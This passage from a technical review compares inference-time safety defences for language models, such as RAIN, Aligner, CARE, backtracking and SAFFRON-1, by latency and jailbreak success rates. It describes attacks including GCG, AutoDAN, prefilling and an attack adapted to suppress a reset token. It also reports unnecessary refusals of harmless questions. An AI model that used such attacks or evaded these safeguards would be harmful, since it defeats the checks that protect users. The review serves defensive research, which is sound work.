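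QAlign averaged 67.1 percent over five tests of general abilities, covering mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and instruction-following, compared with 53.5 percent for best-of-N with the same number of answers. On TruthfulQA, which uses questions that invite common misconceptions, QAlign scored 51.5 percent and best-of-N scored 45.3 percent. Faria and Smith did not test harmful requests or jailbreaks, so QAlign's value as a safety defence is still unknown.

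### Adjusting the whole answer at once

A rewrite takes long because the model produces it token by token. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, avoid this for most of the process. Their method, SEA, represents a draft by its logits, with one set of numbers for each position in the text. It then calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which small changes to those numbers would most improve the answer, and moves all positions at once:

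y_new = y + η × ∇[log p(y) + α r(y)] + noise

In this formula, y stands for the logits, p(y) for the probability that the original model gives the answer, and r(y) for the answer's reward. The step size is η, and α sets the weight of the reward. The noise lets the process explore alternatives. After the last step, the system converts the logits into words and has the model repair repetitions and unfinished sentences.

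Yuan and colleagues timed SEA on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with two A100 chips. They tested safety with AdvBench, a set of 520 plainly worded harmful requests, and a separate classifier graded the answers. Without a defence, 14.4 percent of the answers were harmful. ARGS, the token-by-token search of Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, was by far the slowest method.

| Method | Seconds per answer | Harmful answers |
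|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 7.3 | 8.85% |
| Best-of-128 | 11.3 | 7.11% |
| ARGS | 63.3 | 8.27% |
| SEA, 1 draft, 10 steps | 4.7 | 6.73% |
| SEA, 4 drafts, 10 steps | 5.8 | 4.04% |
| SEA, 4 drafts, 50 steps | 9.2 | 3.85% |

Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 50 made the search take 58 percent longer and prevented one more harmful answer out of 520. Adding three drafts took 24 percent longer and prevented 14, so it was the better use of time. The reward levelled off at around step 30. The comparison doesn't include a time for the undefended model, so it shows that SEA is faster than other searches but not how much it slows a chatbot. Yuan and colleagues concede that SEA is slower than using a model aligned in training.

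SEA had little room to improve a model that already had safety training. On a small instruction-tuned Llama, it reduced the harmful answers from four in 520 to one. It was more useful against prefilling attacks, which force a model to begin its answer in a harmful way. In a test with 50 requests, none of these attacks succeeded against the same model with SEA. Best-of-N became less effective as the forced opening got longer, because every candidate has to continue from that opening, while SEA adjusts all positions together.

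SEA needs access to the model's internal calculations, so it cannot protect a model that an operator rents through an online interface. With four drafts, it also used 48 gigabytes of memory per chip, compared with 28 for best-of-64. With a weaker reward model, the share of harmful answers from a 1-billion-parameter model rose from 5.6 to 10.6 percent, still far below the 66 percent without a defence.

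### A single correction by a small model

Instead of revising an answer repeatedly, developers can train a second model to correct it in one pass. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters to read a question and an answer and write an improved answer. They used about 50,000 examples corrected by people and larger models. Part of the training taught Aligner to copy, so that it would leave good answers mostly unchanged. The same Aligner works with any model whose text it can read.

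The delay is small if Aligner is much smaller than the model it corrects. Suppose decoding time is proportional to model size, and a 70-billion-parameter model takes 4 seconds to write a 200-token answer. The 7-billion-parameter Aligner can then rewrite it in 0.4 seconds, which makes the total time 1.1 times as long. If the two models were the same size, the rewrite would double the time. Ji and colleagues give no timings, but they list the extra computation at inference as a limitation. Aligner delays every request, including harmless ones, but it corrects each answer only once.

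The Aligner paper tested its corrector on 11 models from 2023 and earlier. GPT-4 and human annotators compared each answer before and after correction, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the corrected answer won minus the percentage it lost. For harmlessness, the 7-billion-parameter Aligner averaged +21 points on BeaverTails and +26 on HarmfulQA, another set of harmful questions. The 2-billion-parameter version averaged +20 and +23, so it provides most of the benefit with less delay.

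As with the other methods, models with the least safety training benefited most. Alpaca, an early model with no safety training, gained 47 and 71 points from the 7-billion-parameter Aligner. Llama 2 70B gained 2 and 4 points, and its answers to HarmfulQA became slightly less helpful.

Ji and colleagues also compared Aligner with prompting a model to criticise and revise its own answer. The table gives the gains in harmlessness. "Principles" means revision prompts taken from Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model revises its answers according to written rules.

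| Model | Self-critique | Principles | Aligner, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +15.3 | +9.7 | +26.9 |
| Alpaca 2 7B | +14.4 | +24.1 | +58.9 |
| Beaver 7B | −11.6 | +7.7 | +9.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | +11.1 | +27.4 | +19.5 |

Aligner was best on three of the four, and self-critique made Beaver less safe. However, self-critique improved GPT-4's helpfulness by 26.6 points, while Aligner improved it by 17.5. When a large model revises an answer, it can draw on knowledge that a small corrector lacks. None of these comparisons used jailbreaks, so the results can't be compared with the attack success rates of Kim and colleagues. Aligner also doesn't check its corrections, so the user sees them even if they are still harmful.

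Aligner has to wait for the complete draft, so the user sees nothing for the first 4 seconds. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shortens that wait by correcting one sentence at a time. The large model writes a sentence, a small model copies or rewrites it, and the large model continues from the corrected text. If sentences are 20 tokens long and the small model is ten times faster than the large one, the first sentence could appear 0.44 seconds after prefill. The large model also has to process each corrected sentence before continuing, which adds a little time.

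This arrangement relies more on the large model, because each correction influences what it writes next. With a 2-billion-parameter corrector, Lou and colleagues report a 36 percent improvement in harmlessness on Llama 2 70B, the model that had gained least from Aligner. The benefit again levelled off as more sentences were corrected, and after a certain point the answers became wordier and less helpful. The method also never revises a sentence it has accepted, so it cannot undo an opening that looked harmless but led the answer in a dangerous direction.

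## What does rewinding during generation cost?

A defence that rewinds can return to a sentence it has already accepted, which Stream Aligner can't do. The KV cache entries for the remaining text stay valid, so the delay comes from the deleted tokens and from the checks that determine what to delete. RAIN, the earliest of the methods below, takes about four times as long as ordinary generation. Later methods intervene less often or delete less, and most add much less delay.

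### How RAIN searches

*RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) introduced "rewindable auto-regressive inference", in which a model generates several continuations and checks them for harm before choosing one. The same model generates and evaluates the text, whereas reward-guided search relies on a separately trained reward model.

The search builds a tree. Its root is the prompt plus the text committed so far. Every other node is a token set, a short run of tokens that could come next, and its children are possible continuations. Each node has a probability p, which the model gave it, a visit count n, and a value v, the average safety score of the texts checked so far that pass through it. One search has five steps:

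1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the system moves to the child with the highest v + c × u, and repeats this until it reaches a node without children. The exploration term is u = p × √N / (1 + n), where N is the total number of visits to the node and its siblings.
2. **Self-evaluation.** The model reads the text up to that node and chooses between two labelled options, "harmless" (+1) and "harmful" (−1). The system asks again with the labels A and B swapped and averages the scores, so a model that always picks A scores zero.
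3. **Update.** The system adds the score to the average of every node on the path and raises their visit counts by one. Siblings with a similar meaning get a weaker update.
4. **Expansion.** The model samples several continuations, which become children of the node it has just judged.
5. **Rewind.** The system returns to the root and keeps everything it has recorded.

The exploration term favours continuations that are probable but rarely visited. Without it, the search could settle on the first acceptable branch and miss a better one. If all the children of a node score badly and are similar, the system adds another candidate.

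The weaker update in step 3 saves evaluations. A small separate model measures the similarity between two siblings. If it exceeds a threshold, the system multiplies it by a constant γ to get a weight w, and then uses the score s to update the sibling:

v_new = (v × n + w × s) / (n + w), and n_new = n + w

RAIN runs a minimum number of search iterations, then stops as soon as the most visited branch at the root has a high enough value or the search reaches a maximum number of iterations. It commits that branch permanently and starts a new search from there, repeating this until the answer is complete. If a search reaches the maximum, RAIN commits the most visited branch even if its value is low, so it can still produce a harmful answer.

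### A small tree by hand

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's email account, and the model proposes three openings for its reply. This example uses Li and colleagues' constants, c = 2 and γ = 0.2, with a minimum of three searches and a value threshold of 0.8.

Before the first search, all visit counts are zero, so the system picks the most probable opening, A. The model classifies A as harmful, which gives it a value of −1 and one visit. Opening B has a similarity of 0.8 to A, so its weight is 0.16. Because B has not been scored directly, it also gets a value of −1, but it has only 0.16 visits, so a direct check could soon change that value. Opening C is too different from A to be affected.

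| Opening | p | v and n after search 1 | Selection score, search 2 | v and n after search 2 | Selection score, search 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Start by guessing" | 0.6 | −1, 1 | −0.35 | −1, 1 | −0.12 |
| B: "First, find out" | 0.3 | −1, 0.16 | −0.44 | −1, 0.16 | −0.24 |
| C: "That would be illegal" | 0.1 | 0, 0 | 0.22 | 1, 1 | 1.15 |

The second search picks C, and the model rates it harmless. The third picks C again, then its most probable continuation, "and I can't help with it", which the model also rates harmless. C now has two visits and a value of 1, so the system commits it, whereas ordinary sampling would have chosen it only one time in ten.

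Those few words took three evaluations, each with two readings of the text, and the system never used the continuations it had sampled for A. The outcome also depends entirely on the scores. If the model had wrongly scored A, B and their continuations as harmless, the three searches would have gone to A, A and B, and the system would have committed A without checking C.

### RAIN's results depend on the model's judgement

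Li and colleagues tested RAIN on models from 2023 or earlier, using sensitive questions from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and GPT-4 as the judge. For comparison, the researchers had each model write 500 answers and choose the best one itself. The table shows the share of harmless answers and how often each model's self-evaluation agreed with GPT-4.

| Model | Ordinary generation | Best of 500 | RAIN | Accuracy of self-evaluation |
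|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% | 52% |
| LLaMA 30B | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% | 81% |

On LLaMA 30B, RAIN cut the share of harmful answers from 17.8 to 3.0 percent, while choosing from 500 answers left it at 11.9 percent. RAIN does better because it uses each score to decide where to search next, whereas choosing among finished answers uses the scores only at the end, and a poor judge can't pick out the good ones.

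The two models with 7 billion parameters were barely better than chance at recognising harm. Accuracy rose with size, to 84 percent for LLaMA 65B and 98 percent for LLaMA-2 70B. On GPT-neo, with at most 2.7 billion parameters, RAIN performed about the same as ordinary generation. But although LLaMA-2 13B judged only 61 percent of cases correctly, RAIN raised its share of harmless answers from 91.1 to 98.3 percent. Ten human evaluators found a similar improvement, from 89.5 to 96.6 percent. Averaging many scores apparently allows the search to work with a weak judge, as long as the judge is right more often than not.

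RAIN took 4.36 times as long as ordinary generation on LLaMA 30B, 3.95 times on LLaMA 65B and 3.78 times on LLaMA-2 70B. Li and colleagues observe that the slowdown shrinks as models get safer, which fits the stopping rule, since a safe first choice passes the threshold after the minimum number of searches. But the three models also differ in size, so the effect of safety can't be separated from the effect of size. Li and colleagues put the slowdown from generating 500 samples at 500 times, which assumes that the model writes them one after another instead of in parallel.

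In the running example, a 4.36× slowdown lengthens a 4-second answer to 17 seconds. RAIN can still stream its output because it doesn't revise text once committed. The average token would take 87 ms, within the 50 to 100 ms that Lian and colleagues consider fast enough for fluent reading, but the text would appear in bursts. Unlike the critique-and-rewrite loop, RAIN also delays harmless answers, because it must run a minimum number of searches for every token set.

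RAIN also reduced the success rate of GCG, the automated search for jailbreaks, from 86 to 72 percent on Vicuna 7B, from 83 to 38 percent on Vicuna 13B and from 94 to 19 percent on Vicuna 33B. Again, larger models benefited most. These attacks targeted ordinary generation, and Li and colleagues state that they do not claim robustness against attacks adapted to RAIN. Such an attack could try to manipulate the self-evaluation as well as the answer, and RAIN has no separate evaluator to catch this.

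On LLaMA-2-chat 13B, removing the updates to similar siblings raised the GCG attack's success rate from 19 to 22 percent. Also removing the extra candidates raised it to 25 percent, and removing the exploration term as well raised it to 27 percent. Most of the protection therefore comes from the basic cycle of judging and rewinding.

Li and colleagues suggest avoiding the delay by fine-tuning the model on safe answers generated with RAIN, which they left for future work. Fine-tuning would replace the extra computation for every answer with a single round of training, but the operator would need access to the weights.

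### Rewinding only after an alarm

A system can avoid most of RAIN's work by letting the model write normally and rewinding only when a check fails. *CARE* (Hu, Huang et al., 2025) uses a separate guard model for the checks. The system holds back the latest 40 tokens in a buffer, and the guard reads the whole answer after every 20 new tokens. If the guard finds the answer unsafe, the system deletes the buffer, rewinds the KV cache by 40 tokens and has the model write a short self-criticism, which begins with an apology and replaces the deleted text in the answer. The system can repeat this process up to five times.

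Hu and colleagues tested the method on BeaverTails with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model. Without a defence, 12.3 percent of answers were harmful. Deleting the buffer and sampling again reduced this only to 10.1 percent, because the model often generated similar text again. With the self-criticism, it fell to 4.5 percent. Answer quality dropped slightly, from beating GPT-4o in 58 percent of comparisons with plain resampling to 56 percent with the self-criticism.

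Delay is measured in "wait tokens", which the model generates while the user sees nothing new. The user first waits for the buffer to fill and then for another 40 tokens after each rewind. The self-criticism method averaged 57 wait tokens, which implies about 0.4 rewinds per answer, and plain resampling averaged 66. A more effective correction also saves time because it sets off fewer further alarms. At 20 ms per token, 57 wait tokens take 1.1 seconds.

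This measure leaves out the time the guard takes. A 200-token answer requires about ten checks. If generation paused for each check, and each took 36 ms, as in the SentGuard simulation, the checks would add about 0.36 seconds to the answer, even if it was harmless.

Hu and colleagues found that rewinding further reduced harmful answers more than retrying more often. The share of harmful answers levelled off at about 4.5 percent with more retries on a 20-token buffer. With a single retry and larger buffers, it fell to about 1 percent at 120 wait tokens. This supports SafeSpec's argument for resuming from an earlier point. However, larger buffers make every user wait longer for the first token, whether or not the guard raises an alarm.

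Another version, which needs less computation, rewinds once, steers the rest of the answer away from an unsafe model's predictions and stops checking. At the strongest setting, 3.5 percent of its answers were harmful, compared with 4.6 percent when the system kept checking and intervened only where necessary. But the quality of its answers was lower, because the steering continued after it was no longer needed. The reported wait of 40 tokens equals the length of the buffer, so it apparently omits the wait caused by the rewind.

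### Training a model to rewind itself

A model can also learn to signal that its own answer is unsafe, without a guard. This training changes the model's weights, so it isn't strictly an inference-time defence, but the correction still happens while the model answers. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce a special reset token when their answer becomes unsafe. The system then removes everything before that token from the answer, and the model starts again. The removed text stays in the model's context, where it may help the model recognise what to avoid.

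With this training and greedy decoding, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.5 percent of 1,033 harmful requests, compared with 5.2 percent for the same model trained on the same data without resets. For the smaller Gemma 2 2B, resets reduced the share from 10.8 to 6.1 percent. When answers were sampled instead, 2.8 percent were unsafe from the Llama model that could reset, compared with 14.4 percent from the one that could not. One sampled answer from the model with resets was safer than the better of two from the model without them, so here a learned reset was more effective than an independent retry.

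On these harmful requests, users waited about one second longer on average for the first token they could keep, and the server delivered about 12 percent fewer useful tokens per second. Llama reset in half of its answers, although the ordinary model gave unsafe answers only one time in twenty, so many resets were probably unnecessary. An operator can make resets rarer by lowering the reset token's logit. Lowering it by 5 recovered most of the lost speed at a similar level of safety, but lowering it by 20 doubled the share of unsafe answers. Resets were rare on ordinary requests, and throughput hardly changed.

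Zhang and colleagues tested an attack adapted to their defence, designed to suppress the reset token as well as elicit a harmful answer. They allowed it an hour on a data-centre chip for each request. The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3 8B.

| Attack | Ordinary training | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Forced opening (prefilling) | 85.0% | 2.6% |
| GCG | 62.5% | 16.5% |
| Attack adapted to resets | 73.0% | 21.0% |
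| AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% |

The adapted attack did little better than GCG, probably because it has to prevent a reset at every token. AutoDAN, which generates long prompts in fluent language, was the most successful attack, even though it doesn't target resets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that all the models they tested are still far from adequately robust.

A full reset is wasteful when a long answer goes wrong near the end. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains models to name the type of violation and then give the number of tokens to delete. Suppose a model writing a 200-token answer produces 150 good tokens and then 15 harmful ones. With a full reset, it discards all 165 and takes 7.3 seconds to complete the answer. If it instead uses two command tokens to delete only the 15 harmful ones, the total is 4.3 seconds, 0.3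 seconds more than for an answer without the error.

CARE rewinds the KV cache. Here, the model continues with the deleted passage still in its context, and the display software removes the passage only from the answer shown to the user, which requires only a small buffer.

Sel and colleagues created training data by inserting harmful passages into good answers, so they knew exactly how much the model should delete and how the answer should continue. A second stage rewarded the model for its own corrections. The model earned 1 point for a safe answer, with or without a successful correction. It lost half a point for an unnecessary deletion, 0.2 points for a failed correction and a full point for an uncorrected violation. This training discourages unnecessary deletions, which would delay harmless answers.

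Sel and colleagues tested the models with an attack that places harmful text in the middle of an answer. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the two training stages together lowered the attack's success rate from 81 to 3 percent. The first stage alone lowered it to 5 percent, so the second contributed little on this test.

### Inserting a hidden reminder

A defence may not need to delete much. SafeNudge, described in *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs* (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025), replaces only the latest token. A small classifier checks the activations that the model has already computed for that token. If they indicate an unsafe answer, the system inserts hidden text that begins with "Sorry, I was going to generate an unsafe response" and includes a promise to correct it. The system then repeats the last few visible tokens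 after this text, so that the sentence continues smoothly for the user.

Fonseca and colleagues forced Llama 3.1 8B to begin its answers to 260 harmful requests by agreeing. SafeNudge, which inserts a reminder into the answer, reduced the share of unsafe answers from 55.4 to 25.0 percent. On a version of the model without safety training, it reduced the share only from 82.7 to 72.3 percent. A reminder can only bring out behaviour the model has already learned. SafeNudge inserts at most one reminder per answer because allowing more slowed generation.

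Rewinding raised the time per token from 0.223 to 0.295, an increase of 32 percent. Fonseca and colleagues call the added latency minimal, but that understates it, since a 4-second answer would take 5.3 seconds. The increase is small compared with that of the alternative they tested, which checks every candidate token before choosing one. That method took 3.1 times as long as ordinary generation and still left 45.4 percent of the answers unsafe.

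On ordinary tasks, SafeNudge still took 20 percent longer per token, so much of the delay probably comes from the checks. The model also followed instructions less reliably with SafeNudge, scoring 0.55 instead of 0.61. The undefended model was itself slow. If the times are in seconds, it needed 223 ms per token on an A100 chip, compared with about 8 ms if memory bandwidth were the only limit. The slowdown could be quite different on a well-tuned server.

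### Choosing the safest candidate token

*Root Defense Strategies* (Zeng, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that intervenes at every step instead of waiting for an alarm. A classifier scores the most probable next tokens for harmfulness, and the system picks the least harmful. The classifier is a weighted sum of the main patterns in the model's activations, trained on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. It is too weak to label a single token as safe or unsafe, but it can rank candidates, and the small improvements accumulate over the answer. The method can't help if none of the likely tokens leads to a safe answer.

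Vicuna 7B, a 2023 model with little safety training, complied with 42.3 percent of harmful requests, averaged across three test sets. The defence reduced this to 5.3 percent without making the model refuse more harmless questions. It reduced Llama 3 8B's compliance from 2 percent to zero. The test sets consist of direct requests, so the results provide little evidence about jailbreaks.

To score a candidate, the system needs the activations that would follow from it. Computing them with the full model made generation 1.7 to 2.0 times slower across five models. Zeng and colleagues added a small network that predicts the activations, a technique borrowed from speculative decoding. With this predictor, Vicuna 7B generated 73 tokens per second, compared with 42 without the defence and 21 with the defence but no predictor.

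This doesn't mean the safety check itself saves time, because the undefended model had no predictor and would also have been faster with one. In Zeng and colleagues' formulas, the small network generates the whole answer from the processed prompt, and the full model doesn't check its drafts as it would in ordinary speculative decoding. Some of the speed may therefore come from using a smaller network, which would fit the slight fall in answer quality, from 4.49 to 4.38 out of 5 on Vicuna 13B.

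### Probing the answer and stopping

Models that have just given a harmful answer sometimes add a warning, which suggests that they can detect the harm. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this observation. At randomly chosen steps, its system temporarily adds "Note that this is" to the unfinished answer and measures the likelihood the model assigns to "illegal and unethical" coming next. If the likelihood is high enough, the system stops and returns a fixed refusal. A lightly fine-tuned copy of the model runs this check, while the original writes the answer.

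The average success rate of seven jailbreaks fell from 69.0 to 4.9 percent on Qwen2.5 7B and from 87.7 to 1.8 percent on Mistral 7B. The table shows how the results for three of these attacks on Qwen vary with the number of checks. Zhao and colleagues measured the slowdown on ordinary instructions.

| Steps checked | AutoDAN-Turbo | ReNeLLM | DRA | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 73.3% | 79.6% | 94.4% | 1× |
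| Only the finished answer | 71.2% | 66.9% | 38.5% | not reported |
| 5% | 6.9% | 18.5% | 6.7% | 1.12× |
| 10% | 4.4% | 14.8% | 5.8% | 1.24× |
| 20% | 4.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% | 1.48× |

A single check at the end missed most of the attacks. In one example, the signal was strong in the middle of a harmful guide but had disappeared by the last paragraph, which was about protecting people. Checking 5 percent of the steps caught most of the attacks that the final check missed. Each check takes about as long as 2.4 ordinary decoding steps, and the delay grows steadily with the number of checks. Going from 5 to 20 percent quadrupled the delay and lowered the three attack success rates by only 2 to 6 percentage points.

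When 5 percent of tokens are checked, the checks are 20 tokens apart on average, so safe streaming still requires holding back some text. Stopping needs no new draft, which keeps the delay predictable, but it makes false alarms more serious. An unnecessary rewind makes the user wait a little longer for an answer, while an unnecessary stop gives the user a refusal, as happened with 18 harmless XSTest questions on Qwen2.5. Zhao and colleagues leave gentler responses, such as rephrasing or continuing safely, to future work.

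## What does reward-guided search cost?

Reward-guided search has to rank several candidates for every request, including harmless ones, whereas a defence that stops an unsafe answer needs only a yes-or-no verdict. The delay depends mainly on how many candidates the system generates and how often it scores them. Scoring can happen anywhere from once per answer to many times per token. Measured slowdowns range from 1.9× to more than 100×.

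### Best-of-N

Best-of-N calls the reward model only once per draft. If each draft is safe with probability p and the reward model makes no mistakes, the method fails only when all N drafts are unsafe, which happens with probability (1 − p)^N.

Real results can be much worse than this formula suggests. *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, with a prefilling attack. Without a defence, 89.7 percent of the answers were harmful. By the formula, choosing from 32 drafts should have reduced that to about 3 percent, but 58.2 percent were still harmful. The formula assumes that all prompts are equally hard, but for many prompts the model probably wrote 32 harmful drafts, leaving no safe one to choose. The reward model may also have picked a harmful draft when a safe one was available.

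The chip can generate drafts in parallel with little added delay until it runs out of spare capacity. Sixteen parallel attempts added almost no delay in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' mathematics tests. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, used far more drafts on V100s, an older data-centre chip. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote a single answer in 1.1 seconds, but best-of-N took 29 seconds with 100 drafts, 58 with 200 and 145 with 500. Batching still cut the average time per draft to 0.29 seconds, but the total time grew in proportion to N.

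### Scoring every candidate token

ARGS, published in 2024, uses the reward model at every step. It takes the k most probable next tokens and gives each candidate v the score

score(v) = LM(v) + w × r(text + v)

LM(v) is the main model's score for the token, r is the reward for the text so far with the token added, and w is the weight of the reward. The standard version picks the token with the highest combined score, while another version samples each token with probability proportional to the exponential of its combined score.

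The main model supplies all k candidates in one forward pass, but the reward model returns only one number per text, so it has to read k different texts. The time per step is therefore

T = T_LM + k × T_r

where T_LM is the time for one pass of the main model and T_r the time for one reward call. Dividing by T_LM gives a slowdown of 1 + k × T_r / T_LM. With ten candidates and a reward model as large as the main one, that comes to 11×. The 1.9× that Khanov and colleagues measured implies that each call took only about 9 percent as long as a pass of the main model. This is plausible, because their main model had 2.7 billion parameters and their reward models for it had 125 or 350 million.

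Later tests with larger reward models were much slower. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), ARGS took an average of 14.05 seconds per prompt with main and reward models of about 8 billion parameters each. The paper gives no time for ordinary generation, but a 128-token answer would take 2.6 seconds at 20 ms per token, which would make the slowdown about 5.5×. Ji and colleagues tested ARGS on V100 chips with 20 candidates and a 7-billion-parameter reward model. They measured 82 seconds with ARGS and 1.1 seconds without it, a slowdown of 75×, while the formula predicts only 21×. The formula assumes that the reward model keeps a KV cache between steps, and an implementation that reprocesses the whole text for every candidate would take far longer.

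An operator can reduce the delay by lowering k, the number of candidate tokens considered at each step. Khanov and colleagues found little difference in average reward between 10 and 40 candidates. ARGS can also stream its answer, because it commits to one token at a time.

The main weakness of reward-guided search is scoring unfinished text. Reward models usually learn from complete answers, but an opening such as "If you mix these two cleaners" could lead to a warning or to instructions. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) blame this mismatch for the poor results of ARGS in their tests. A variant, PARGS, trains the reward model on partial answers, but it gives each one the label of the complete answer, even if the harm came later. CD-Q, which predicts the finished answer's reward, did best of the three.

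### Why tree search did worse than best-of-N

Other methods generate several partial answers at once and score them along the way. Beam search extends each partial answer in several ways and keeps the continuations with the highest scores. Monte Carlo tree search, like RAIN, explores a tree of continuations and can look ahead before choosing a branch. Both work well on mathematics problems, so Qiu and colleagues tested whether they also make answers safer.

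Computation was measured in TFLOP, or trillions of arithmetic operations. At about 90 TFLOP, attacks still succeeded about 50 percent of the time against best-of-N, 70 percent against beam search and 80 percent against Monte Carlo tree search. For comparison, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, so writing a single 32-token answer takes only about 0.5 TFLOP, not counting the prompt.

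Qiu and colleagues attribute the poor results of tree search to its frequent reward calls. Although their reward model, Llama Guard 3 1B, was an eighth the size of the main model, the calls added up. Tree search also can't use a majority vote among final answers, as it can in mathematics, because questions about safety have no single correct answer.

This small test used a tenth of a dataset of harmful requests and limited answers to 32 tokens. The precise attack success rates that Qiu and colleagues list for it are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that it used about 32 prompts. If so, one prompt changes the rate by about three percentage points, and the gap between best-of-N and beam search is about six prompts. The methods ranked in the same order in a larger comparison, described below.

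### A score that depends on an arbitrary limit

More exploration did make answers safer. When beam search tried four continuations of each partial answer instead of two, attack success fell from 78.1 to 56.2 percent. Computation rose from 122 to 320 TFLOP. To judge whether the improvement was worth it, Qiu and colleagues defined an efficiency score:

efficiency = ln(limit / TFLOP) / attack success rate

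The limit on computation was 500 TFLOP for beam search and 100 TFLOP for Monte Carlo tree search. With these limits, more exploration scored as less efficient for both methods. But recalculating the scores with a limit of 5,000 TFLOP shows that this result depends on the limit.

| Search | TFLOP | Attack success | Efficiency, original limit | Efficiency, limit of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 2 continuations | 122 | 78.1% | 1.80 | 4.75 |
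| Beam search, 4 continuations | 320 | 56.2% | 0.80 | 4.89 |
| Monte Carlo, no lookahead | 81 | 90.6% | 0.24 | 4.55 |
| Monte Carlo, 2 steps of lookahead | 87 | 87.5% | 0.16 | 4.63 |

With the higher limit, more exploration scores better in both cases. The ranking changes at a limit of about 3,800 TFLOP for beam search and about 700 TFLOP for Monte Carlo tree search. A low limit reduces the score of any method whose compute use comes close to it. A search that used exactly 500 TFLOP would score zero under the original limit, even if it blocked nearly every attack. A high limit makes the logarithms almost equal, so the score mostly reflects safety.

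Regardless of this score or the limit, tree search did worse than the strongest of the older methods on both safety and compute. Beam search used 320 TFLOP and left attack success at 56 percent, while the older method used 190 TFLOP and left it at about 40 percent.

### Scoring all next tokens in one call

An ordinary reward model needs K calls to compare K possible next tokens. SAFFRON-1 replaces it with a model that reads the text once and returns a reward for every token in the vocabulary, just as a language model returns a logit for each. If s is the text so far and a is a possible next token, the output satisfies

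M(s)ₐ ≈ R(s + a)

where R is the ordinary reward model. The search keeps N partial answers. At each step it considers the likeliest next tokens for each of them and keeps the N continuations with the highest predicted rewards.

To train the new model, Qiu and colleagues had Llama Guard score 4 million partial texts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. They then trained a copy of Llama Guard to predict each score without seeing the last token. Scoring every possible next token would have taken too much computation, so each example covers only the token that came next in the text. Most predictions were within one point of the original score, on a scale from −10 to +10. Tokens that never appeared in the training data have unreliable scores, so the search excludes them. Many of these tokens are not English, so excluding them could make it harder for the language model to answer in other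 languages.

SAFFRON-1 also stores the KV cache as a tree in which candidates share the entries for their common opening. Two 32-token candidates with the same first 20 tokens need 44 entries instead of 64.

In the main comparison, Qiu and colleagues gave every method about as much computation as best-of-32 and again limited answers to 32 tokens. They used prefilling attacks based on two sets of harmful requests.

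| Method | Attack success, Ai2 Refusals | Attack success, Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

SAFFRON-1 was the safest on both sets. It needed roughly 60 TFLOP, a third of what the strongest older method used, to lower the attack success rate to about 40 percent. But many attacks still succeeded. On HEx-PHI, the rate fell from 82.7 percent with one partial answer to 49.7 percent with 16 and 33.6 percent with 64.

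Qiu and colleagues report how much computation the search uses but not how long it takes. On a server with spare capacity, the delay could be small, because the main model can extend all N partial answers in one batch and the reward model can score them in another. If time is proportional to model size, the reward model adds an eighth to the time for each step, a slowdown of about 1.13×. An ordinary reward model could also score all its candidates in one batch, so on such a server the single call mainly saves capacity. On a busy server, it would also save time. The search keeps several different answers open, so it cannot stream text until they all begin with the same text.

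Both test sets contain only harmful requests, so they don't measure over-refusal. Qiu and colleagues illustrate answer quality with selected examples, in which SAFFRON-1 refuses in more varied language than a model trained to resist prefilling. They mention no safety classifier other than Llama Guard, so the scores that guided the search may come from the same model that graded its output. An operator needs a new reward model for every main model that tokenizes text differently.

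FaRMA, which Rashid and colleagues proposed earlier in 2025 for alignment in general, also aims to reduce the number of reward calls.

### Scoring segments and dropping weak drafts

A system can also make fewer reward calls by scoring longer pieces of text. For a 200-token answer, ARGS with ten candidates per token needs 2,000 calls. A system that writes ten versions of each 20-token segment and keeps the best needs only 100, but it generates 2,000 tokens instead of 200 because it writes every candidate segment in full. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the reward model is large or the server can write the candidates in parallel.

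CARDS, a method from 2024, uses the main model's uncertainty to decide where a segment ends, so that each segment is a meaningful unit. If a segment's reward is too low, CARDS samples another version. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) argues that finding these segment boundaries adds unnecessary computation, and uses segments of fixed length instead.

Speculative Rejection starts like best-of-N but drops weak drafts while the model is still writing. Suppose it begins with 16 drafts of a 200-token answer and drops half of the remaining drafts at 50, 100 and 150 tokens. It generates 1,500 tokens, compared with 3,200 for best-of-16. The user still waits for a complete answer, so on an idle server this saves capacity and memory but not time. TreeBoN also drops weak drafts early, but it searches a tree, so it can write several continuations of a promising opening.

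Both methods depend on early scores predicting the final one. Quamar and colleagues tested this with 50 prompts and found that the correlation between early and final scores rose steadily as the answer grew. Dropping drafts earlier saves more computation but is therefore more likely to discard a good answer.

### Searching hardest at the start

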